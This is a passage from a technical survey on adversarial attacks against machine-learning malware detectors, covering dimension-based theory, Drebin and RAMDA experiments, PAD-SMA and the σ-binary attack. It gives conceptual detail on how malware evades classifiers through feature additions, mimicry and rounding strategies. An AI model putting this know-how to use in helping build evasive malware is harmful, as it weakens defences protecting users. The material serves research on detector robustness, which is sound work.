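As $n$ grows, the number of features changed rises, but their share of the total falls. Which matters depends on what limits the attacker. Someone looking at an altered photograph notices the overall change, so a fixed number of altered pixels is harder to see at higher resolution. For images, it is therefore reasonable to say that attacks get easier as the share falls.

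A malware author's effort depends mostly on how many features they change. Each added feature takes work, and a longer feature list in the detector does not reduce that work. Grosse and colleagues allowed a budget of 20 features, which is too small for the bound to guarantee evasion even at $n=100$, where 30 changes are needed for the guarantee. At $n=10{,}000$ the guarantee requires 303 changes, which could be several times the number of features the app had to begin with. A larger $n$ strengthens the attacker's guarantee only if the budget grows faster than $\sqrt n$.

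Feature counts can exaggerate the attacker's work, though, since a single piece of inserted code may change dozens of features. For detectors that read raw bytes, the share of bytes changed is a more natural measure, because an attacker can add a block of any size in one operation. If the bytes of a 2-million-byte file were independent, changing about 4,300 of them, or 0.2%, would be enough to evade detection. The attacks that Lucas and colleagues used for training could add 1% to a file, or about 20,000 bytes for a file of this size. But the bytes of a program depend heavily on one another, and appending new ones leaves the existing ones unchanged.

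### Detectors that make no errors

The argument so far assumes that the detector misclassifies some unaltered programs, so it does not apply to a detector that classifies them all correctly. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a theorem that also covers this case. It applies to vectors whose entries can take any value between 0 and 1, so the feature space is an $n$-dimensional cube with volume 1.

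The theorem makes two assumptions. The detector must assign the label "malware" to at most half of the cube's volume. And the probability density of malware must have a finite maximum, $U$, which is 1 if malware is spread evenly over the cube and larger if it is bunched together. Then, for a randomly chosen malicious vector, the probability that the detector either misses it already or will miss it after at most $k$ changed entries is at least

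$$1-2U e^{-k^2/n}.$$

The proof starts from the part of the cube that the detector labels benign. This part fills at least half the volume, so by concentration of measure all but $2e^{-k^2/n}$ of the cube lies within $k$ changes of it. Malware that cannot evade the detector within $k$ changes must lie in the remaining volume. Since the density never exceeds $U$, that volume holds at most a share $2Ue^{-k^2/n}$ of all malware. With 10,000 features and $U=1$, 230 changes are enough for 99% of malware to evade detection.

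The theorem would no longer apply to malware if a detector labelled more than half the cube malicious, so that it flagged anything unfamiliar. It would apply to benign programs instead, and small changes to most of them would set off false alarms.

The assumption about density is much stronger than it sounds. If malware occupies only half the range of each feature and is spread evenly within that half, $U$ is already $2^n$. With 10,000 features, the theorem then guarantees nothing until the attacker can change more than 8,326 of them. The theorem does not apply to Drebin's vectors at all, because every entry is exactly 0 or 1. The vectors occupy only the corners of the cube, which have no volume, so $U$ is infinite.

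Shafahi and colleagues did not conclude that high dimension itself makes classifiers vulnerable. They imagined enlarging MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical ones. Doubling the width of the images quadruples the number of dimensions. They proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same relative to the length of the image's vector, since that length and the distance an attacker must move the image both double.

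In the researchers' experiments, normally trained networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, so the extra weakness came from ordinary training, not the digits. The classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs (3,072 dimensions), was far more vulnerable than the one for enlarged digits (3,136 dimensions), with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which makes their distribution less concentrated.

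A malware detector can therefore have fewer effective dimensions than features. For example, a thousand features that always change together act as a single dimension.

### Steep slopes in neural networks

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, look for the cause of adversarial vulnerability in the classifier instead of the data. Their reasoning is similar to the linear example, but they also account for how the weights shrink as the input dimension grows.

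Engineers start training a neural network from random weights. To keep signals at a steady strength from one layer to the next, they make the typical weight proportional to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Consider a single unit with $d$ inputs, and suppose an attacker shifts every input by a small amount $s$ in the harmful direction. Each shift changes the output by about $s/\sqrt d$, and there are $d$ of them, so the total is

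$$d\cdot\frac{s}{\sqrt d}=s\sqrt d.$$

Increasing the number of inputs from 500 to 10,000 makes the attack about 4.5 times as powerful. If the weights did not shrink at all, it would become 20 times as powerful.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same $\sqrt d$ growth holds for many deep networks, almost regardless of their layer arrangement. The proof assumes independent random weights with an average of zero, and units that pass on positive signals and block the rest. It considers only very small changes to the input, for which the network behaves almost linearly. Since training destroys the randomness of the weights, the theorem strictly covers only untrained networks.

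They therefore trained networks on CIFAR-10 images at several sizes, enlarging the images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. Vulnerability still grew with image size after ordinary training and after mild adversarial training. Stronger adversarial training gradually weakened this trend until it disappeared, at about the point where accuracy on unaltered images began to fall. Adversarial training can thus remove vulnerability that comes from redundant inputs. But the networks' slopes were much steeper on test images than on training images, and this gap also grew with $\sqrt d$, so training may only partly flatten the slopes on samples the network has never seen.

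How the result applies to malware again depends on the attacker's budget. The $\sqrt d$ growth assumes that the attacker may shift every input a little, so the total change allowed grows in proportion to $d$. If the attacker can change only a fixed number of 0/1 features, the same theory implies that the attack weakens as $d$ grows. Each change has an effect of about $1/\sqrt d$, so 20 changes have about 4.5 times less effect on an untrained network with 10,000 inputs than on one with 500. To keep the effect constant, the number of changed features must grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$, which is the rate in the concentration bound.

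Trained malware detectors can differ greatly from this picture. For a detector with 545,000 features, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 0.0014, whereas the most influential features in the FakeInstaller example contributed between 0.5 and 1.12 each. If some benign-looking features have weights of that size, changing a few of them may be enough to evade detection, whatever the dimension.

### Data that leave room for a robust detector

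The main objection to the geometric argument is that features in real data depend on one another and the data are not spread out. Permissions appear alongside the functions that need them, and programs built from the same libraries share groups of features. Diochnos and colleagues themselves warn that the bounds proved so far don't cover the distributions behind images, voices and other data of practical interest.

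Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They call such data concentrated, but "localised" is harder to confuse with concentration of measure, which helps the attacker most when data are spread out.

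Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that hardly any of one class lies within twice the attacker's budget of the region another class occupies. With this added condition, they prove that a robust classifier exists. It gives each class its own region plus a margin around it as wide as the budget, so an attacked sample ends up inside the margin of its own class.

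The construction also works for Hamming distance, and for malware the gap between classes can be half as large because nobody alters the benign programs. Suppose every malicious program differs from every benign one in more than $k$ features. Then, regardless of the number of features, a detector that flags every vector within $k$ changes of a malicious program would catch all malware altered by up to $k$ changes and raise no false alarms.

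Pal and colleagues also constructed a case in which Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee is empty. The data lie on the surface of a sphere in $n$ dimensions. One class sits inside a small cap, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the surface. The guarantee is empty because the density of the first class increases without limit towards the cap's centre. A flat cut along the edge of the cap separates the classes robustly. The first class's distance from the cap's centre is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1, so an attacker who can move a point by 0.01 can push only a tenth of that class across the edge, however large $n$ is.

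The example shows that high dimension alone does not make adversarial examples inevitable. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that training will find the robust classifier, because their proof establishes only that one exists and gives no general method for finding it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data contain enough information to identify it, but no algorithm in the broad class that learns only from statistical averages of the data can find it efficiently.

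Separation may be the harder condition for malware to meet. FakeInstaller hides in copies of popular apps, so some of its samples may differ from a benign app in only a few features. If an attacker can alter the malware until its features match those of a benign app, no detector using those features can flag the malware without also flagging the app. More adversarial training would not help, but adding a feature that distinguishes them might.

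### Two image studies from 2026

Two recent studies tested these ideas on image classifiers. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks to separate the effect of resolution from that of content. They used pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and AI-generated pictures, which the networks had to match to the programs that made them. They shrank each picture to four sizes between 64 and 400 pixels a side. At each size, they trained four kinds of network, each separately with no defence, with adversarial training, and with each of two methods of cleaning up the image before classifying it.

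They first checked whether the classes were localised by measuring the volume of a box that held all the images in each class. They wrote this volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, so a larger $\lambda$ means a more localised class. At image sizes from 32 to 96 pixels, the average $\lambda$ ranged from 0.80 to 2.91, and it rose with resolution in all three collections.

Such values of $\lambda$ make Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee useless for typical attacks. In the version for images, $\gamma$ is the average squared change the attacker may make per pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The guarantee becomes meaningful roughly when $\pi\gamma$ exceeds $\lambda$. Typical successful attacks had a $\gamma$ of $10^{-4}$ or less, which puts $\pi\gamma$ at about 0.0003 at most. The estimates of $\lambda$ are rough, because each class had so few images that the researchers had to add tens of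 thousands of rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies. But the estimates would have to be too high by a factor of more than 2,000 for the guarantee to be meaningful.

The larger images were easier to attack, whereas they should have been safer if localisation were enough to protect a classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took the most robust network at each image size and measured the average squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images. Between 64 and 400 pixels, the change needed fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and more than 20 for AI-generated ones. The most robust network was nearly always adversarially trained, so adversarial training did not remove the trend.

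Adversarial training still helped a great deal. On the food pictures, it increased the change needed to fool one standard network, ResNet-50, about 23-fold at 64 pixels and 33-fold at 400. The adversarially trained network at the highest resolution was more robust by this measure than the undefended one at the lowest.

These figures are averages per pixel value, and the number of values grows 39-fold between the smallest and largest images. For the most robust food classifiers, the total distance an attacker had to move the image rose about 2.6-fold. As in the concentration bound, the attack became easier per value but harder in total. On the AI-generated pictures, however, the total distance needed to fool even the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and the data or from the design of the networks.

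Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer evidence that the networks are at least partly responsible. They asked how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to a class such as "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They generated many such images, each time starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident, and then estimated how many independent directions the images varied in.

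For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, the region for each class extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of a class varied in only about 10 by the same measure. A second measure gave about 20 dimensions for the photographs and at least 500 for the network's regions. Most images in those regions look like noise to a person. A region with nearly as many dimensions as the space comes close to every point in it, so an attacker needs to change a picture of a dog only slightly for the network to classify it confidently as a cat.

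Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller regions. The most robust still had regions of about 250 dimensions, 25 times the figure for real photographs. One network that withstood attacks on 43% of images had regions of 1,397 to 3,016 dimensions, so a classifier can become considerably more robust and still confidently label a huge range of meaningless inputs. This is only a correlation, as the researchers did not test whether shrinking a network's regions directly would make it more robust. Even so, it helps explain how classifiers can be vulnerable even when images are localised. Pal and colleagues' robust classifier stays close to the data, whereas these networks confidently label inputs across nearly the whole space.

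Both studies concern only images. A malware detector built from a similar neural network may well confidently classify feature vectors unlike those of any real program, but attackers can exploit this only if they can make working malware with such vectors. That has to be tested on malware, because it can't be determined from the theorems or the image studies.

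## Whether malware feature spaces bear the argument out

Bostani and colleagues tested the argument directly by adversarially training Android malware detectors in a large feature space and a small one, then attacking both with methods that produce working apps. Their study, Rubik, took more than six months and involved over 1,000 trained detectors. Adversarial training usually worked better in the small space, as the argument predicts. But the two spaces differ in so many other ways that size may not be the reason.

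### Drebin against RAMDA

The large feature space consists of the 10,000 most distinctive Drebin features, and the small one consists of RAMDA's 379. Bostani and colleagues used two collections of apps, DREBIN20 (about 150,000 apps) and APIGraph (about 323,000), each roughly 10% malware. They trained linear support vector machines (as in the original Drebin), shallow decision trees and deep neural networks on each collection.

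The main experiment made half of the malware available for alteration during training. The alterations were made with PGD or JSMA, which change feature vectors without checking whether a real app could have them. The limit on altered features ranged from 5 to 100 in steps of 5, giving 20 hardened detectors for each combination of dataset, feature set, model and search method.

Each detector then faced two attacks with the same budget used in its training. PK-Greedy, Pierazzi and colleagues' white-box attack, inserts code from benign apps. EvadeDroid uses only the detector's verdicts. Both attacks started from 1,000 malicious apps that the detector had caught.

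Some detectors resist an attack fairly well without any adversarial training, so a high robust accuracy may owe little to the training. Bostani and colleagues therefore measure relative robustness,

$$R_{\text{rel}}=100\times\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v},$$

where $R_v$ is the ordinary detector's robust accuracy in percent and $R_h$ is the hardened detector's, against the same attack and budget. If training raises robust accuracy from 20% to 60%, it gains 40 of the 80 points available, so relative robustness is 50%. An increase from 80% to 90% also scores 50%, although far less malware now gets through. The measure is useful for judging the training, but it doesn't show which detector is safer.

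The main result on dimension comes from neural networks trained with JSMA on DREBIN20. Of the 20 networks using Drebin features, 12 had a relative robustness above 50% against PK-Greedy, compared with 17 of the 20 using RAMDA features.

The gap was much wider for a linear model trained on EvadeDroid's altered apps and then attacked with PK-Greedy. At a budget of 65 features, the robust accuracy gained from training was 0.5% with Drebin features and 31.7% with RAMDA's. This is an extreme case, since the gains were 47.3% with Drebin features and 65.4% with RAMDA's when PGD supplied the training samples.

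Neural networks trained on one of the two realistic attacks also transferred better to the other in the small space. The table gives their gains in robust accuracy.

| Features | Attack used in training | Budget | Tested on PK-Greedy | Tested on EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | PK-Greedy | 50 | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| Drebin | EvadeDroid | 80 | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| RAMDA | PK-Greedy | 90 | 63.2% | 31.0% |
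| RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 50 | 86.0% | 84.8% |

Testing against PK-Greedy alone would not have revealed the first network's almost complete failure against EvadeDroid. Such failures can be avoided even in large feature spaces. At the same budget of 50, a Drebin network trained with JSMA gained 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid, even though many of its training vectors may have matched no real app.

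The smaller feature space does not always have the advantage. Decision trees trained with JSMA gained 46.8% against PK-Greedy with Drebin features but only 11.3% with RAMDA's smaller set, at similar budgets (70 and 75).

### What the comparison isolates

Bostani and colleagues explain the advantage in terms of blind spots, regions of feature space with little or no training data, where the detector's output is arbitrary. They argue that a small, dense space has fewer blind spots, so the search for adversarial examples during training can find a larger share of them. To check this, they plotted how often training and attack changed the same features, and found considerable overlap for the RAMDA networks that resisted both attacks. But they show plots only for RAMDA, which doesn't establish that the overlap was lower in Drebin's space.

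According to McFadden and colleagues, RAMDA leaves out the hardware components and network addresses that Drebin records. A given piece of inserted code may therefore change many Drebin features but only a few of RAMDA's. If so, a budget of 50 features would let the attacker insert different amounts of code in the two spaces. McFadden and colleagues also found that RAMDA is not intrinsically robust, so the comparison is about how well adversarial training works there.

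Clean accuracy also differs between the two feature sets. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Before hardening, the neural network scored 88.9% with Drebin features and 82.8% with RAMDA's, while the linear model scored 86.1% with Drebin features and 71.3% with RAMDA's. PGD training at a budget of 65 cut the linear model's score to 76.2% with Drebin features and 51.0% with RAMDA's.

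Robust accuracy counts only malware, so a detector can raise it by flagging more samples, whether malicious or benign. The RAMDA model that gained 65.4% against PK-Greedy had an F1 score of 51%, which is what a detector would get if it caught all the malware but about two of every three alarms were false. By contrast, the linear RAMDA model that gained 31.7% after training on EvadeDroid kept its F1 score almost unchanged, at 71.2%, so extra false alarms are unlikely to explain its gain.

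A budget of 65 features covers 17% of RAMDA's feature space but only 0.65% of Drebin's 10,000 features, so the Drebin detectors may have trained on too small a part of their space. Bostani and colleagues tested this by raising the training budget for Drebin to between 100 and 800 features while keeping the attacker's at 100 or less. The linear model did not improve, the neural network improved slightly against EvadeDroid, and the decision tree improved against PK-Greedy at some budgets. A larger training budget alone therefore doesn't seem to close the gap, though even 800 features are only 8% of the space.

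Chance may also account for some of the differences. Bostani and colleagues fixed the random seed for each detector because repeating the training would have taken too much computation. One RAMDA decision tree had a robust accuracy of 58.1% at a budget of 50, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. If a small change in the settings can have such an effect, a difference of five networks out of 20 is suggestive but not conclusive.

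### Changing only the number of features

A clean test would change the number of features without changing the information available to the detector or the options open to the attacker. The image studies came close by enlarging pictures with copied pixels. No malware study appears to have done the equivalent with adversarially trained detectors. It would be hard to do with real features, since removing one nearly always removes information too.

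Grosse and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing this argument, though it did not include adversarial training. They cut Drebin down to its manifest features while keeping the data, the network's design and the attack the same, and the attack succeeded far more often. If a large number of features were the problem, one would expect it to succeed less often.

Their attacker could only add manifest features, which made up 43% of the full set of 545,333. The other 57% came from the code, which the attacker could not change. The cut removed all the code features and kept the manifest features. Evasion became easier because the detector had lost every feature the attacker couldn't change.

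Grosse and colleagues also selected features by mutual information, which measures how informative a feature is about whether an app is malicious. With up to about 1,600 of the most informative features, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time and needed about 12.5 additions on average, compared with 15 on the full set. At 1,700 features, success fell to about 60%, close to the original rate, although results varied considerably between similar networks. When they kept the least informative features, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on average.

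Detectors with few features can also differ widely in how easily they are evaded. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, attacked one neural network that used 330 Android permissions and another that used 500 Drebin features. Most of their attacks evaded the first network every time, but no attack evaded the second more than 33% of the time. The permission data contained only 398 apps, so the comparison is weak evidence about features, but it does not support the idea that a small feature count protects a detector.

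### Blind spots and mimicry

Fewer features can make evasion easier because some evasion happens outside blind spots. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways for altered malware to get past a detector. In blind-spot evasion, the malware's feature vector lies far from both the malicious and the benign training samples. Retraining can fix this, because the detector can learn to flag that region without flagging benign programs. In mimicry, the altered malware has the same features as benign software, so retraining cannot fix it.

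They express the difference as a sum. Let $E(f)$ be the error rate of a detector $f$ on ordinary programs and $E_a(f)$ its error rate after an attack. Let $f^*$ be the best possible detector for ordinary programs and $f'$ the best possible one for the attacked data. Then

$$E_a(f^*)-E(f^*)=\underbrace{E_a(f')-E(f^*)}_{\text{due to the features}}+\underbrace{E_a(f^*)-E_a(f')}_{\text{due to the learning}}.$$

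Suppose an attack raises the error rate from 2% to 40%, and the best detector retrained on the attacked data still misclassifies 10%. Retraining can remove 30 points of the 38-point increase, and the other 8 come from mimicry. The formula assumes the attack stays fixed, so an attacker who adapts to the retrained detector may cause more errors.

Maiorca and colleagues tested retraining on a detector of malware in Flash, a format once common for web animations. The detector counted just 50 features, chosen from the file's structural elements and its calls to system functions, and the attacker could only add to these counts. Retraining on 3,000 altered samples helped little. After 100 additions, all the malware evaded the support vector machines, retrained or not, even with the threshold set to allow 5% false positives.

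To find out why, they estimated how far the attacked malware overlapped with benign files and used this to derive an upper limit on the error rate of the best possible detector. A hundred additions raised the limit by 0.076 when the attack targeted the original detector and by 0.131 when it targeted the retrained one. This suggests that retraining closed some blind spots and that the remaining evasions were closer to benign software.

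Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the features themselves are at fault, but these numbers don't support a claim that strong. The limit would be 0.5 if the two classes were identical, and a rise of 0.131 is well short of that. The estimate also assumes that both classes follow bell curves with the same spread. Retraining barely reduced accuracy on ordinary files, which they attribute to the altered malware still differing considerably from benign files. Some of the evasion probably still exploited blind spots, and repeated adversarial training might have removed more of it than their single round did.

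### How dropping a feature can help or harm

A toy detector with four features shows how one kind of evasion can increase while the other decreases. It records whether an app requests permission to send text messages, whether it contains a login library, whether it contains a map library, and whether it deletes the record of messages it has sent.

Suppose the malware in the training data has the messaging permission and deletes records, but has neither the login library nor the maps library. No benign app deletes records. Benign apps without the messaging permission occur with every combination of the two libraries, and benign apps with it always have the login library, with or without the maps library. The attacker can add libraries but can't remove anything.

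| Features kept | Possible vectors | Vectors absent from training data | Absent vectors the malware can reach | Benign vectors the malware can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 16 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| All but record deletion | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All but the map library | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With all four features, the malware can reach three vectors that were not in the detector's training data by adding one library or both. It may evade detection at any of them, but adversarial training can teach the detector to flag all three without adding false alarms, because no benign app deletes records.

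Dropping the record-deletion feature gives malware that adds the login library exactly the same vector as a benign messaging app, so no amount of training can separate them. The detector still looks much safer when measured by the number of unseen vectors, which falls from nine to one.

Dropping the map library instead also leaves three features, but the attacker can then reach only one unseen vector and no benign vector. Training on that unseen vector makes this detector immune to added libraries. Although both smaller detectors have three features, only this one can be protected.

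### Which features to count

For a linear detector, it is easy to say exactly which features matter to an attacker who can only add them. If the attacker can choose features one by one, the largest possible drop in an app's score from $k$ additions is

$$\Delta_k(x)=\max_{\substack{T\subseteq A(x)\\|T|\le k}}\ \sum_{i\in T}(-w_i),$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of features that the app lacks and the attacker can add. Only features with negative weights increase the sum. A feature that the attacker can't add never enters it, and neither does one that the detector ignores. The attack succeeds if $\Delta_k(x)$ is at least the app's margin above the threshold.

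Much of Drebin's size comes from features that are likely to have little influence. Grosse and colleagues report that 310,447 of the 545,333 features in the original set are network addresses, most of them unique to a single app. An address that occurs in one training app is almost no help in classifying other apps, so adding a million more would greatly enlarge the space but give the attacker little to use. Podschwadt and Takabi got the same accuracy with 1,000 Drebin features as with 500.

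In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), a FakeInstaller app and an app from another malware family both needed more added features to evade detection when the detector spread its reliance more evenly across features. This fits the formula, because no single addition can then lower the score by much.

However, the evenness of a model's weights is not a reliable measure of safety by itself. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained 200 linear spam filters and found almost no correlation between how even a filter's weights were and how many changes were needed to evade it. They suggest this is because evenness does not account for how the data are distributed.

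Zhang and colleagues also compared detectors with equal numbers of features. They represented malicious PDF files by how often each of 114 keywords occurred, and assumed an attacker who could add keywords but not remove them. They selected 23, 46, 68 or 91 of the 114 features in two ways. The first method used only ordinary accuracy, while the second also used simulated attacks to favour feature sets that forced the attacker to make more changes.

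At each size, the second method generally detected malware better under attack, with no significant loss of accuracy on unaltered files. It mostly chose keywords that are more common in malware, which are hard to disguise if the attacker can't delete anything. The results varied considerably between runs, and few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The advantage was clearer against an attacker working from a substitute model.

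The same idea works on Windows programs. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, replaced EMBER's thousands of features with 40 that are hard to change without the malware's source code, such as the number of functions a program imports. They then ran eight attacks on 200 detected malicious programs and measured the share that the detector still caught whichever attack was used. Without adversarial training, switching to these features raised that share from 81.0% to 98.5% for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and from 0% to 93.5% for a detector that classifies each program by its most similar training samples.

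The 40 features made both detectors somewhat worse at ranking malicious programs above benign ones; the random forest's score fell from 96.2% to 94.6%. Gimenez and colleagues changed both the number and the kind of features, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either. But Grosse and colleagues also cut the number of features and got the opposite result. The obvious difference is that they removed features the attacker couldn't change. Gimenez and colleagues used attacks from a standard toolkit and limited each to 60 seconds, so a more determined attacker might be able to alter some of the 40 features.

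A larger feature space can still make adversarial training harder, as Bostani and colleagues argue, because the search has more combinations to cover. But only features the attacker controls add combinations. If a detector has 10,000 features and the attacker can add 20 of them, each program has $2^{20}$ variants, about a million, and a defender could check them all. If it has 379 features and the attacker can add 300, there are $2^{300}$ variants, a number with 91 digits. Features the detector ignores don't count either, since adding them doesn't change the verdict.

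## How adversarially trained detectors fare against attacks they were not trained on

Adversarial training prepares a detector for the altered vectors in $S(x)$, the set available to the training search. A later attack can evade the detector by finding a vector in $S(x)$ that the training search missed, or by making changes that $S(x)$ doesn't include, such as adding a new kind of code or altering more of the file. A more thorough training search helps against attacks that search $S(x)$ better, but it can't prepare the detector for changes outside the set.

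McFadden and colleagues point out that a new Android attack usually combines a new search method with a new set of program changes, so either could explain its success. In Bostani and colleagues' study, adversarial training gave the Drebin network almost no protection against an attack it hadn't trained on, and either the search method or the program changes may be the reason. The comparison is clearer when experimenters keep the permitted program changes the same and vary only the search.

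### PAD-SMA and the search for the worst case

If the training search always found the worst change in $S(x)$, no other search could find a worse one. In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) tried to get closer to this ideal with a two-part detector. The main part is a neural network that labels an app malicious or benign. A second network checks for adversarial inputs by scoring how unusual the app's vector looks. If the main network labels an app benign but the second network's score $g(x)$ is above a threshold, the system sets the app aside as suspicious. An attacker therefore has to both get a benign label and keep $g(x)$ from exceeding the threshold.

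During training, the search looks for the altered vector $\bar{x}$ that maximises

$$J(\bar{x})=L(\theta,\bar{x},1)-\lambda\,g(\bar{x}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the check gets. The loss $L$ of a neural network has many peaks, and a gradient search can get stuck on a low one. Li and colleagues therefore designed the check so that $g$ is convex, or shaped like a bowl. Subtracting a steep enough bowl from a bumpy surface leaves a single peak, which a gradient search can climb.

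They proved that if the bowl is steep enough, the search closes in on the worst case at a known rate. After $T$ steps, the remaining gap in $J$ is at most

$$e^{-rT/d}$$

times the gap at the start. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $r$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how sharply $L$ and $g$ curve.

This guarantee is very weak when there are many features. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, the factor is at least 0.99, so the theorem guarantees that the search closes no more than 1% of the gap. Guaranteeing half would take more than 6,900 steps. The condition on steepness also doesn't always hold. Li and colleagues measured the curvature of $J$ on two collections of apps, and on one of them, Malscan, $J$ still curved upwards in some directions. The search may do far better than the theorem guarantees, but only experiments can show whether it does.

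They tested a version called PAD-SMA, named after the "stepwise mixture of attacks" used to train it. At each step, three versions of PGD each generate a candidate change. One focuses on the most influential feature, one moves every feature by the same amount, and one moves features in proportion to their influence. The search keeps the candidate that gives the highest $J$ after rounding to 0s and 1s. It can remove features as well as add them, wherever Li and colleagues judged that an attacker could.

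Li and colleagues tested PAD-SMA on Malscan, a dataset of about 23,200 Android apps from 2011 to 2018, half of them malicious. They used 15 gradient-based attacks that took both parts of the detector into account and could change any number of features. PAD-SMA caught at least 83.45% of the altered malware under every attack. Ten of the attacks also apply to an ordinary network with no check, which caught none of the altered malware under nine of them.

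The 83.45% figure excludes a mimicry attack, which makes malware resemble benign apps and doesn't use gradients. When the attacker could imitate 30 different benign apps and keep whichever result worked, PAD-SMA caught only 53.68% of the malware. It also wrongly flagged 8.58% of unaltered benign apps, compared with 2.73% for the ordinary network.

Li and colleagues then applied three of the attacks to actual apps and compared PAD-SMA with commercial antivirus scanners. PAD-SMA did about as well as Microsoft's scanner, better than McAfee's and Symantec's, and worse than Avira's and ESET's. The comparison disadvantaged PAD-SMA because the attacks used knowledge of its features but not of the scanners'.

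### A better search of the same features

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) attacked PAD-SMA and seven other neural-network detectors with a new search, σ-binary. They used Malscan and 10,000 Drebin features.

The new search, σ-binary, addresses a weakness in how earlier attacks handled 0/1 features. Rounding the fractions from a gradient search can undo the evasion. For example, if a search gets an app past the detector by raising ten features from 0 to 0.3, rounding to the nearest whole number sets all ten back to 0, restoring the original app. σ-binary rounds the most heavily changed features first and stops as soon as the detector classifies the app as benign. It also favours solutions that change few features.

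Changing only the rounding method raised an older attack's success rate against PAD-SMA from 8.25%, with the better of the two usual methods, to 36.82% with the new one.

The table shows how often σ-binary succeeded. AT-rFGSM is a network trained with the random-cutoff search of Al-Dujaili and colleagues. AT-MaxMA is trained on whichever of three PGD versions does the most damage to each sample. The last column gives the share of unaltered benign apps that each detector flags, counting suspicious apps as flagged.

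| Detector | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | Median changes needed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 3.1% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 | 6.5% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 | 9.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 | 10.4% |
| Four networks with an added check | 91.20–97.45% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 4.3–10.6% |

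σ-binary evaded PAD-SMA 94.56% of the time when there was no limit on changes, compared with 16.55% for the most successful of the 15 attacks in the original evaluation.

Most of this difference appears even without the new attack. In the original evaluation, one version of PGD got 4.1% of the malware past PAD-SMA, and another got 0.6%. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi report 79.90% and 75.52% for the same two versions. They ran each attack for 10,000 steps, compared with 200 for the first version in the original evaluation, tuned the attacks to each detector, and used the better rounding. The two studies' copies of PAD-SMA were probably not identical, since their error rates on unaltered apps differ slightly, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points. PAD-SMA looked robust largely because the earlier attacks stopped too soon or rounding undid their evasions.

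Adversarial training still made evasion considerably harder. The median successful attack needed 4 changes against the ordinary network and 30 against AT-MaxMA. If an attacker can change only 10 features, AT-MaxMA lets through about a quarter as much malware as the ordinary network. It also does better than PAD-SMA at 10 and 50 changes, but PAD-SMA leads by two points when there is no limit, so the better choice between them depends on how much an attacker can change.

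Some of this protection may come from flagging more apps of every kind. AT-MaxMA raises three times as many false alarms as the ordinary network, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi didn't adjust the detectors to a common false positive rate. All the false positive rates in the table are far above the 0.1% that many detection tasks need, and raising the thresholds to reach that rate would make evasion easier.

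Other features of the experiment favour the attacker. σ-binary was given full knowledge of each detector and changed only feature vectors, so some of its successes may not correspond to working apps. The results for unlimited changes are the least realistic, because they include evasions that might require rebuilding most of an app. But one piece of inserted code can change dozens of features, so a budget of 50 changes may be feasible.

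### Adding a check for adversarial inputs

Four of the detectors in the table combine a malware classifier with a check for adversarial inputs, but lack PAD-SMA's repeated training of both parts against new attacks. Two of the checks look for unusual activity inside the main network, one adds "adversarial" as a third possible verdict, and one uses the same kind of convex score as PAD-SMA. None made evasion noticeably harder. The median number of changes needed to evade them was 4, the same as for the ordinary network, and with 20 changes σ-binary evaded all four every time.

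The checks probably failed because they had learned to recognise much larger changes. For example, the convex check had trained on vectors in which random noise had overwritten at least half the entries. An app with four unusual features out of 10,000 is much closer to an ordinary app than those vectors are.

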